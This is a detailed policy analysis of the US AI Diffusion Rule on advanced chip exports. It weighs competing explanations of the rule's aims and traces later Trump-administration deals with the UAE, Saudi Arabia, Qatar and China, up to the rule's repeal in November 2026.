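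Outside analysts also tend to infer a government's purpose from the likely effects of its policy, which works only if officials foresaw and wanted those effects. In early 2025, CSIS reasoned that Trump would probably keep and expand the rule because it fitted his priorities so well, but he dropped it that May. The rule's provisions are more reliable evidence than such inferences, so each explanation below has to fit the provisions.

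### Keeping the most powerful AI in American and allied hands

CSIS wrote that the rule's stated objective was to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier. Rhodium Group inferred three aims, including concentrating frontier training in the United States and trustworthy partner countries. Egan thought it reasonable to want to stop other countries from importing enough chips to suddenly overtake the United States.

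Carnegie found the clearest case for control in a June 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He expected AI to become the main instrument of competition between states within a few years. A government hosting data centres could then steal model weights or seize the buildings. Carnegie compared this danger to Iran's nationalisation of British oil interests and Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal.

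Supporters of control also feared a race among many countries. The United States and China already had reasons to cut corners on safety, and each additional country at the frontier would leave developers less time for testing. This argument applies even to a perfectly secure and honest company, so it could explain why BIS would have refused frontier weights to a Malaysian company that passed every inspection. Fear of theft cannot easily explain that refusal. But the same argument would also weigh against sharing weights with France and Japan, unless officials expected to coordinate with them more easily.

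This explanation fits the limits on training and the quotas that lagged behind the largest clusters. It seems to fit less well the exemption for small orders and the unrestricted use of paid services, which a government trying to hoard AI would probably not have allowed. Supporters of control could reply that they never wanted to hoard AI in general. The think tank CNAS endorsed the rule's core security objectives in *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), its comments to the Trump administration, and asked for small quantities of chips to keep flowing easily. It wanted to keep cap-like restrictions on countries able to overtake the United States, and named the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

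Allowing small orders and open services is therefore consistent with controlling frontier AI. The quotas for national validated users are harder to reconcile with that control, because BIS did not limit how many Emirati companies could each have their own quota.

CSIS also argued that the policy would cause unnecessary resentment. Few middle-tier countries were serious contenders in AI, but they would still resent being told that they may not try. CSIS accepted that Washington might find this resentment acceptable if it expected human-level AI within two or three years.

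### Stopping diversion to China

Much of the press treated the rule as a measure against China that happened to affect other countries. CSIS made this case more carefully, arguing that American cloud companies choose sites with cheap power and few obstacles, and that some of those places are hard to protect from Chinese influence. Each new data centre abroad is another route by which chips could reach China. The caps would have left fewer spare chips to divert.

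Malaysia is the best example. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity there by 2027. That is about nine to 18 times the power that all the chips under Malaysia's cap would have needed, depending on the chips' age. ByteDance could not import advanced chips itself, but it could rent them from companies that had bought them legally. A limit on chips in Malaysia would have restricted such rentals even without smuggling.

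Concern about diversion also explains the shipping rules, the checks on chips' locations and the ban on dependence on Chinese suppliers. It doesn't explain why American universal users had to keep half of their computing power in the United States. BIS trusted allies enough to let them import unlimited numbers of chips.

According to Rhodium Group, defenders replied that the ratios would change little at first, because well over half of the world's AI computing was already in the United States. BIS wanted to steer future construction. If so, the 50% limit is weaker evidence of motive, since a government gives up little by requiring what companies already do. But the reply does not explain why BIS wanted future construction to stay in the United States rather than go to allied countries.

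Rhodium thought the conditions were mainly aimed at the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had announced large plans for frontier AI. That would explain why the caps seemed arbitrary elsewhere. However, BIS had required licences for both countries since 2023 and could have kept those requirements without restricting Poland or Switzerland. CSIS even expected the Emirates to welcome the rule because it made approvals more predictable. BIS may have preferred a general rule to one that singled out two rich partners, but there is no direct evidence of this.

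### Preventing proliferation while sharing the benefits

Heim (2025) gave the most sympathetic explanation, which resembles the official one. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, he described the rule as an attempt to preserve American and allied leadership, manage security risks and spread useful technology at the same time. He thought BIS had chosen computing power as its means of influencing all three.

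The reasoning is similar to that behind nuclear controls, which let a country run power stations if it accepts inspections but don't let it build weapons. Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, had already proposed a similar approach for chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Governments that wanted large quantities would have to protect model weights and check who was using their data centres, and might also have to establish AI safety institutes. Small purchases would generally be exempt.

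This explanation fits much of the rule, since BIS exempted small purchases, adopted similar security conditions and left AI services open. But BIS did not make a country's quota depend on having a safety institute, and the rule put few safety duties on American developers. The treatment of frontier weights also fits poorly, because a scheme based on safeguards should eventually let a company that accepts all of them qualify for what they protect.

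A defender could reply that more owners of frontier models would make the race more dangerous, however well the models were secured. That makes the argument for non-proliferation almost the same as the argument for control, and the two can't be told apart from the rule's provisions alone. The difference would have become clear later, when BIS either relaxed the restrictions once safeguards existed or kept them. CSIS recommended clear requirements for moving up a tier, with an intermediate tier for countries that had invested heavily in AI and agreed to enforce export controls better. BIS could have included such a route from the start if safeguards had been its main concern.

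### Bargaining with other governments

The case of the Emirati technology company G42 is the best evidence for reading the rule as leverage. BIS began requiring licences for chip exports to the Emirates in 2023, and G42 then got American chips only after months of negotiation. It sold its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and became a partner of Microsoft. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) reported that officials saw the deal as a success but found the process too slow to repeat country by country. They wanted standard terms that could replace some of these negotiations.

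Several provisions look like those terms. National validated users could not use Chinese suppliers, and a government could double its country's cap by giving assurances. The clean energy requirement in the White House fact sheet seems odd, but it also fits. A month earlier, Carnegie had listed clean energy commitments among the concessions Washington might demand for chips, along with votes at the United Nations and access for American forces.

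But BIS gave away much that it could have bargained with. Every middle-tier country could buy up to the basic cap and place small orders without promising anything. BIS also offered governments no way to earn frontier weights or a place in the top tier.

Poland's experience is another reason to doubt that leverage explains the rule. A government that uses chips as leverage has to tell its partner what it wants in return, and Standerski said that Biden's officials could not even explain why Poland was in the middle tier. They had only a week left in office, so they may have run out of time. Leverage seems to explain the Gulf states' terms much better than it explains why Poland got the same ones.

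### Helping American cloud companies

CSIS expected the rule to send middle-tier customers to American cloud companies. It argued that data centre developers borrow heavily to put up specialised buildings and need tenants quickly to repay the loans. A Malaysian owner waiting for validated status could not fill its racks with advanced chips, while an American company with universal status could move in at once. The owner would probably lease the building to the American company. Customers would then put their data and software on that company's systems, and moving to another provider would become expensive.

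Rhodium Group warned that foreign governments might bring competition cases against the arrangement if it favoured American companies too heavily. SemiAnalysis put the phrase "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" in the title of its study of the rule. CSIS used that study for its figures.

The 7% limit is the main evidence against this explanation, because it restricted American companies even where they could have sold much more. Oracle and Microsoft lobbied against the rule, which makes it unlikely that BIS wrote it for them. Their opposition does not prove that the rule would have harmed them overall, since a company can dislike a restriction even if it hurts rivals more.

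Officials also had a security reason to prefer American providers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they wanted these providers to keep Chinese customers from renting advanced chips. BIS could more easily inspect and punish a company based in the United States than one in Malaysia. The advantage for American cloud companies was probably a side effect that officials accepted, and some may have welcomed it.

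None of the five explanations covers the whole rule. The aim of controlling frontier training explains the most provisions, including the 50% limit if officials preferred training to happen in the United States over even allied countries. The aims of preventing diversion and gaining leverage explain many of the conditions on the chips that BIS was willing to share. Carnegie thought the rule was full of compromises from a long and sometimes contentious process, in which officials with different aims would each have won some provisions.

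### Whether the caps would have pushed countries towards Chinese suppliers

Opponents argued that the rule would defeat its own purpose. Oracle said it would most help Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Polish industry experts also warned that restricted countries might turn to China, according to Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025). Earlier American export controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign competitors grow.

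The administration had taken this possibility seriously for a year before it published the rule, but argued that China had too few good chips to export. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips. Officials expected few exports as long as Chinese companies were stockpiling and smuggling foreign chips for their own use.

The evidence available in early 2025 mostly supported them. CSIS reported that Huawei's Ascend 910B performed 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's newest chips. Only two of 263 AI models with known hardware had used Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis expected China to produce 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies installed 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. Rhodium found that none of the data centres Huawei was building in the Middle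 East and North Africa had the hardware needed for AI. Swissinfo observed that no other country came close to producing the latest chips.

Some of the Chinese supply was made abroad. According to Egan, Huawei had used a shell company to obtain more than 2.9 million advanced chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Huawei's better product, the 910C, combines two such chips, so these would have been enough for at least 1.4 million 910Cs, or most of the output that SemiAnalysis expected. Without them, Huawei would have depended on SMIC, but SMIC was improving. Rhodium cited a report that the share of usable Ascend chips from SMIC's production line had risen from 20% to 40% in a year.

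Later evidence shows that China remained short of computing power. Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official who had joined Anthropic, said in Senate testimony in December 2025 that Chinese laboratories were copying from American models partly to make up for that shortage. China's reliance on smuggled chips in 2025 and the Horinger data centre's small size compared with Colossus 2 in November 2026, both described earlier, point to the same shortage. A country this short of computing power could not have supplied India, Malaysia and the Gulf states with large numbers of advanced chips, so the administration was right about supply from 2025 to 2026 and Oracle was wrong.

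American companies could not get enough chips either. CNAS wrote in 2026 that chip production had come to limit how fast AI data centres could be built. Nvidia could therefore probably have sold other customers most of the chips that the caps kept out of middle-tier countries, which weakens the industry's argument about lost sales.

The administration's case was weaker for later years and for less demanding uses. Carnegie noted that running a finished model may require fewer of the newest chips than training one, so China could compete sooner in that area. Beijing could also choose to export chips for political reasons while its own companies lacked enough. The caps never took effect, so nobody could observe how governments would have responded to reaching one.

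China was already much stronger in models than in chips. A week after BIS released the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model about as capable as OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time. DeepSeek charged about 4% as much as OpenAI for its use. A middle-tier country could run R1 on Nvidia chips in its own data centre or rent it from an American cloud company, so it could become dependent on Chinese models without buying Chinese chips.

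The rule might have encouraged this, because BIS exempted published weights and so gave middle-tier developers a reason to publish. But CSIS noted that a cloud company could not know before a large training run whether its customer would publish the result, and might refuse the job to be safe. Middle-tier developers would then have had even more reason to adapt models already published by others, many of them Chinese.

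CSIS thought the greatest long-term risk to the United States was that middle-tier countries would seek independence from both it and China. They might pool their chips across borders or design simpler ones for particular industries. Egan found signs of a similar wish in Europe, where the Dutch parliament had voted for a Dutch-controlled national cloud and the EU hoped to raise $230 billion for AI computing. But Rhodium expected even the most ambitious of these national plans to rely on Nvidia and American cloud companies. The rule was only one of Europe's reasons for seeking independence, since by the spring of 2025 its governments were also in dispute with Washington over trade and security.

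## What Washington did after dropping the rule in May 2025

Most of the countries that had objected to the Diffusion Rule got what they wanted when the Trump administration dropped it. For the next eighteen months, companies in Poland, Switzerland and India could buy as many advanced chips as they could afford, without a licence. The Gulf states still needed licences, as they had since 2023, and the administration used them to obtain investment in the United States and tighter security. It also reserved most of the chips in the United Arab Emirates and Qatar for American companies.

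### The announcement of 13 May 2025

In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the Commerce Department's two reasons for dropping the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, as Nvidia and Oracle had complained. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", which was Poland's complaint. BIS promised a formal rescission and a replacement rule but gave no date for either.

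Jeffery Kessler, the new under secretary in charge of BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He promised "a bold, inclusive strategy" towards "trusted foreign countries" while keeping American AI away from adversaries. He did not say which countries he trusted or how a country could earn that trust. The announcement ended with a promise to "maintain global AI dominance", a blunter term than the "leadership" Biden's officials preferred. Commerce objected to the rule's burden on companies and its insult to partners, not to the aim of staying ahead.

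The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued three guidance documents the same day. One of them, *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), dealt with Chinese companies that train models on chips in other countries, as ByteDance could in Malaysia. A seller might need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use the chips to train a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS also threatened to blacklist foreign companies that trained such models, even if they had broken no American rule. The law firm WilmerHale explained in *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) that although the guidance was not a regulation, it could trigger licence requirements because exporters could no longer claim ignorance.

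The guidance put nothing in place of the Diffusion Rule's limits on customers from friendly countries, so an Indian company could now rent as much computing power as it liked.

BIS issued separate guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, BIS presumed that three Ascend models violated American controls, so companies anywhere took a legal risk if they used, sold or financed them. BIS had a real basis for this, because Huawei had bought from TSMC through a shell company. But the guidance also made the main alternative to Nvidia riskier to buy on the same day that BIS freed most countries to buy from Nvidia. BIS had reason to issue it both to enforce its controls and to help sell American chips, so the guidance does not show which mattered more.

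*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a later BIS rule, describes what non-enforcement meant in practice. BIS was applying the worldwide licence requirement only to groups of countries that had needed licences before 2025, and to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The administration had therefore kept the headquarters test against China but dropped every ceiling on Poland, India and Brazil, which was consistent with its objection to giving countries "second-tier status".

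Dropping the caps put little of the American lead at risk, at least in the short run, because no such country was close to catching up and American companies were buying most of the chips that Nvidia could make. The decision therefore does not show that Trump's officials were content for these countries to catch up.

### What the Emirates got and what they gave

Two days after the announcement, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the American and Emirati governments presented a plan for a 5,000-megawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US Department of Commerce said that G42, the Emirati company that had given up its Huawei equipment to get American chips, would build it. American cloud companies would use it to serve customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area with nearly half the world's population. At the power consumption used earlier, the finished campus could run about 7.5 million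 H100 equivalents, roughly what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed all middle-tier countries together under their caps.

Malay Mail (2025), citing two unnamed sources, reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, possibly until 2030, with 100,000 a year for G42. If all 500,000 were B300s, one year's imports would equal about 1.9 million H100s, or 38 times the rule's country cap.

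American companies would have received the other 400,000 chips a year, equal to about 1.5 million H100s. Under the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit, the five largest American owners could together have placed about 850,000 H100 equivalents in the Emirates at the end of 2025. Trump's officials were therefore willing to let far more American-owned computing power leave the country than Biden's had been.

Washington asked the Emirates for commitments in return. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the White House said the Emirates had committed to build or finance data centres in the United States "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE. The Emirates also promised to align their national security regulations more closely with American ones and to prevent diversion.

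With this bargain, as with the Diffusion Rule's location limits, officials expected growth abroad to bring growth at home. Biden's BIS restricted companies to achieve this, requiring an American universal user to keep at least two chips in the United States for every one it placed in the middle tier. Trump's negotiators instead got the Emirates to agree to a one-for-one match, funded with their own money.

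#### From the draft to the first delivery

The United States was slow to license chip exports to the Emirates, and in October 2025 it approved them only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 insisted that it had the security to house and own the chips itself. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reported that the two countries would match each other's investments dollar for dollar, and that G42 would receive 20% of the chips later.

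On 19 November 2025, the US Department of Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) confirmed that each company would get that amount. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements that Commerce called "rigorous" but did not specify. G42 again promised to match in the United States what it built in the UAE, according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

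If each GB300 counts as one B300 chip, 35,000 of them come to about 133,000 H100 equivalents. Under the Diffusion Rule, G42 could have had 100,000 in the Emirates at the end of 2025, 120,000 early in 2026 and 170,000 that spring if it had national validated status, though Biden's BIS might never have granted it. Trump's approval therefore allowed more than Biden's quota for a few months and then less, until Commerce gave G42 more. Because the two amounts are so close, the deal doesn't by itself prove a new openness to foreign ownership.

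Delivery took longer still. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived and that more were on the way, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which gives no number. Under the draft described a year earlier, the Emirates could have imported 500,000 chips by the end of 2025. The ambassador may have been talking only about chips under the new partnership, since Microsoft had already sent some to the Emirates under older licences. Even so, the 500,000 figure is not evidence of how many chips Washington shared, because it comes from a draft that was still being negotiated.

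The State Department kept security central to the arrangement. After a joint meeting with the UAE in March 2026, it promised continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance" and noted G42's progress on a controlled environment for the chips, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 and its American partners were also exploring a shared monitoring system.

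#### The July 2026 rule and the question of who owns G42

In July 2026 BIS turned much of the arrangement into regulation. It moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, the list of trusted destinations that Biden's drafters had decided was too long to serve as their top tier. For most countries in that group, BIS was not enforcing any licence requirement on AI chips. It kept one for the Emirates and exempted only buyers it had approved by name or category:

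- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027.

Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

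Unlike the American companies' approvals, those for G42 and Core42 expire, and both firms have to apply again unless they "become U.S. companies" by the expiry date. By September 2026, G42's executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. In February, G42 had also built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centres.

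A company that has met these demands and still holds only a temporary permission is much like the Malaysian company that could pass every inspection and still not receive frontier weights under the Diffusion Rule. A wish for American ownership fully explains both cases, which fear of smuggling does not. A milder explanation is that an American parent company is easier to sue and fine, and BIS did leave G42 a way to renew its permission without changing owners. If G42 is still Emirati in April 2027, what BIS does then should help show which explanation is right.

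BIS publicly justified the July rule by citing the Emirates' help against Iran, including a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign there, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* described the wider chip access as a reward. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) pointed to the Emirates' growing importance in American strategy towards Iran and to new revenue for American technology companies.

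This is much clearer evidence of leverage than anything in the Diffusion Rule. Biden's officials had not made clear to Poland why it was in the middle tier or what it could do to change that. The Emirates knew what Washington wanted, provided it, and received better terms within months. BIS itself linked those terms to the help against Iran, though the timing does not prove that the help was decisive, because the two governments had already been negotiating over chips since 2025.

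### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's plans were also much larger than its first licence. In May 2025, Humain, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, planned to install up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems and as much again from AMD over five years. The first order was for 18,000 GB300s, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. That November, Commerce authorised 35,000 chips, almost twice that order, but they would use only about 90 megawatts, less than a fifth of the planned Nvidia capacity.

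In October 2026 Humain added 84 megawatts to its Nvidia plans, 50 of them for an American customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Under such an arrangement, a Saudi state company can own the data centre while an American company uses most of the new computing power. CSIS had expected the Diffusion Rule to produce similar arrangements in Malaysia. The pattern has appeared in the Gulf without the rule, which suggests that the size and wealth of the American companies explain it at least as much as any limits BIS wrote.

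Qatar reached its agreement on 23 November 2026. The US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) put the total at up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's official name for AI since that autumn.) Up to 200,000 of these chips would go to data centres operated by American companies, and up to 100,000 to QAI, Qatar's national AI company. Commerce mentioned rules on physical access, remote access and customer vetting. It also cited Qatar's promise of an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion and the American trade surplus with Qatar, neither of which has much to do with chip security.

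The national company's share of the chips is a third in Qatar, compared with a fifth in the draft for the Emirates. In both countries, most of the chips would go to American operators. But a government that wanted to deny the Gulf any computing power of its own would be unlikely to concede 100,000 chips. If QAI's chips were all B300s, they would equal about 380,000 H100s, more than the 320,000 that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a validated Qatari company in 2027.

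That comparison depends on which chips QAI buys, because Commerce set the limit in chips rather than TPP and did not name a chip model. Under the terms as announced, every improvement in Nvidia's products between now and 2028 would increase the computing power Qatar may receive. The negotiators may not have thought much about this, or the full agreement may deal with it.

*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, described the Gulf approvals as part of a broader strategy of "Compute Diplomacy". The name fits, but Washington could bargain this way only with countries that needed licences, as the Gulf states did. It could not ask Poland for investment in return for chips that Poland was already free to buy.

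### Exporting the whole American stack

For other countries, the administration relied on promoting American AI exports. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Commerce and State Departments were to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for allies, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. A full-stack package covers every layer of an AI system, from chips, data and models to security and applications. Alongside the plan, Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program to promote these packages.

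The International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that runs the programme, said its purpose was to "preserve and extend American leadership in AI" and to reduce international dependence on adversaries' technology. Sullivan had used the words "preserve and extend" in January 2025 when defending the Diffusion Rule. Officials in both administrations probably took them from stock Washington phrases, so the match doesn't prove a common plan, but Trump's officials used them for their own goal after calling the rule counterproductive.

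The two administrations differed more about dependence. Biden's BIS had assumed that middle-tier countries would want American services and concentrated on limiting their chips. The Exports Program was meant to win them as customers for American chips, models, security and applications. A ministry that buys all of these from one American group will find it hard to replace any of them. The order cites dependence on adversaries as its concern, and it is intended to make buyers rely on American suppliers instead.

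Commerce launched the programme in October 2025 but did not begin accepting proposals until 1 April 2026, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported delays and some confusion. Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected and called the effort "a race America has to win". Officials worried that they had too few staff to carry out the programme.

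On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 groups. Nineteen companies lead them, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a list of the groups' packages, and that chosen packages will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

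Salesforce's package, for example, offers AI agents that run in the company's own cloud, on American infrastructure. A customer would receive a service and own neither the chips nor the weights. Other packages include hardware, so foreign buyers may also get chips through the programme.

By late 2026 the programme had produced a list of approved sellers, but being on the list does not mean a company has exported anything. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had warned in June that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Official promotion costs the government very little, so the programme is only modest evidence that it wants to spread American AI. Large federal loans to poorer countries would be much better evidence, because the United States would be paying for the diffusion.

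### Chips for China

Chip sales to China are the hardest part of the record to reconcile with Kessler's promise to keep American AI from adversaries. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but in July it agreed to allow sales. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. In December he announced that Nvidia could also sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government.

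The H200 was a much bigger concession, with nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. It has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a certain speed. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceeded these limits.

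Sellers had to show that the sale would not delay chips for American customers, and that production for China would not use factory capacity needed for the United States. Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips in the United States before they left. Total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.

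BIS said these conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not "exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Under Biden, BIS had given middle-tier companies a fixed quota about a generation behind the frontier. Under Trump, it let China buy older chips, and at most one for every two sold in America. Officials in both administrations expressed the American lead as a ratio or a delay, and were willing to share whatever left that lead intact.

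Under the ratio, China could in principle have received 50,000 H200s once Nvidia had shipped 100,000 to American customers. That is as many as the Diffusion Rule would have let India license for unvetted buyers in three years. The comparison shows how far Trump's officials had moved the line between friend and adversary on this one class of chip, though it is a little unfair to them, since India faced no cap by then.

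BIS did not list the revenue share among its conditions. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications, so officials needed another way to collect the money. In the same week, Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips that included the H200. These chips come from factories in Taiwan, but the required laboratory test brought them into the United States, where the tariff applied, before they went on to China. The test also has a real security purpose, which is to confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence specifies.

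BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries, and for Chinese companies outside China. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence for H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen, but BIS would normally refuse it the same chips for one in Malaysia. This difference makes more sense if officials wanted every sale to pass through the United States, for inspection, revenue or both, than if they mainly feared Chinese military use, which would be easier to detect in Malaysia.

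To allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% cut, the administration must have judged the danger tolerable or smaller than the benefits. One possible benefit is taking sales from Huawei, and another is revenue. The terms fit both, but they are hard to reconcile with BIS's policy statement of May 2025, which warned that training models for Chinese companies on advanced chips could help China's military intelligence.

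The change in policy does not show how many chips were sold, because each sale still needed a licence and a buyer whose own government would allow the purchase. Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 in 2025, when Washington was already willing to sell it.

### The replacement rules that officials drafted

BIS promised a replacement rule in May 2025, and officials worked on several versions that they did not adopt. Before the announcement, they had discussed replacing the three tiers with agreements between governments. A draft that became public in July 2025 would have required licences for AI chips sent to Malaysia and Thailand, to stop diversion to China. BIS did not issue that draft at the time, but the 2026 rule required licences for those two countries and three others and exempted companies based in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's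 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The most ambitious draft, which officials were debating according to press reports in March 2026, was a worldwide system with stricter requirements for larger chip orders. Orders of up to about 1,000 chips would have gone through a simple review. For orders of 200,000 or more, the buyer's government might have had to give security guarantees or invest in American AI data centres.

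This draft would have extended the Emirati bargain to the whole world. It would also have brought back two central features of the Diffusion Rule by requiring licences for friendly countries and setting stricter terms for larger orders. The main difference is that Biden's rule set a ceiling that a country could raise only once, while the draft would have let a rich country keep buying as long as it kept paying.

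The administration did not adopt this draft, which shows only that some officials wanted the policy enough to write it down. Still, the drafts help explain why the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months. Officials who only wanted to keep the old rule in reserve would have had little reason to keep writing new ones. It seems more likely that officials could not agree on whether to control sales to friendly countries at all.

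### How the two administrations' terms compare

The table compares the Diffusion Rule with the Trump administration's conduct up to the autumn of 2026.

| Question | Biden administration | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Who could own large clusters outside the top tier? | Vetted American and local companies, up to published limits | Anyone in most countries; in the Gulf, mainly American companies, with smaller amounts for national ones |
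| Who decided? | BIS, under published quotas, with a yearly review by State, Energy and Defense | Negotiators for each deal; for Emirati buyers, the commerce secretary after consulting two other officials |
| Were the terms public? | Yes, and the same for every middle-tier country | Partly; press releases gave totals, and BIS published a list of approved Emirati buyers |
| What did the recipient give? | Security measures, separation from Chinese suppliers and, for a higher cap, government assurances | Security measures, investment in the United States and, in the Emirates, matching data centres and help against Iran |
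| Could China buy advanced chips? | Normally no | H200s and similar chips, case by case, from January 2026 |

Companies could plan around Biden's terms because they were public. Under Trump, a Gulf company had to wait for its government to reach a deal and then hope that Commerce would include it, as G42 found in October 2025. But G42 could improve its position by negotiating, while a Polish company could have done nothing to obtain frontier weights under the Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration also stopped enforcing the rule's control on model weights when it dropped the rule, although in June 2026 Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for a few weeks.

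Officials in both administrations said they wanted the United States to lead the world in AI, and they acted on that aim. Trump's officials quietly kept the headquarters test against Chinese companies, although they had strong political reasons to discard Biden's policies and did not need to keep this one. They put American customers first when they allowed sales to China, and BIS wrote that wider Emirati access must not compromise the construction of data centres in the United States. The two administrations therefore differed mainly in how they pursued primacy.

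Yet the two administrations seem to have understood primacy differently. Biden's officials cared most about where the largest clusters were and how far behind everyone else's would be. They barred validated companies, including American ones, from training frontier models in middle-tier countries without permission. The public terms of the Gulf deals contain no such ban. The full agreements may include one, but the size of the 5,000-megawatt campus in Abu Dhabi suggests that Washington doesn't intend to keep frontier training out permanently.

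Trump's officials cared more about who owned the chips and whose technology the world used. They let American companies build abroad on a scale that the 7% limit would have prevented, but they gave G42, an Emirati company that had met their security demands, a licence with an expiry date and invited it to become an American company. Under the Diffusion Rule, G42 might have owned 320,000 H100 equivalents in 2027 while remaining Emirati.

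## The November 2026 repeal and the controls that replaced the rule

BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule's tiers, caps and quotas on 19 November 2026. In the same document it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies based in the United States. It also restricted how much computing power data centres abroad could rent to Chinese companies. BIS also repealed the control on model weights, although five months earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

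### The legal gap of 2025 and 2026

For eighteen months before the repeal, the rule was still law, but BIS had promised not to enforce it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* gave the last compliance date as 15 January 2026, which passed without anyone having to comply. The unenforced rule caused little trouble for sales to Polish or Indian companies, but considerable trouble for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China.

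The difficulty came from where the headquarters test sat in the regulations. BIS had introduced the test in § 744.23 in November 2023, as a restriction on a type of buyer. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the Diffusion Rule moved it to § 742.6. When BIS promised in May 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, an exporter could reason that the test in § 742.6 would not be enforced and that the original in § 744.23 no longer existed. On that reading, a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's newest chips as freely as a Malaysian company.

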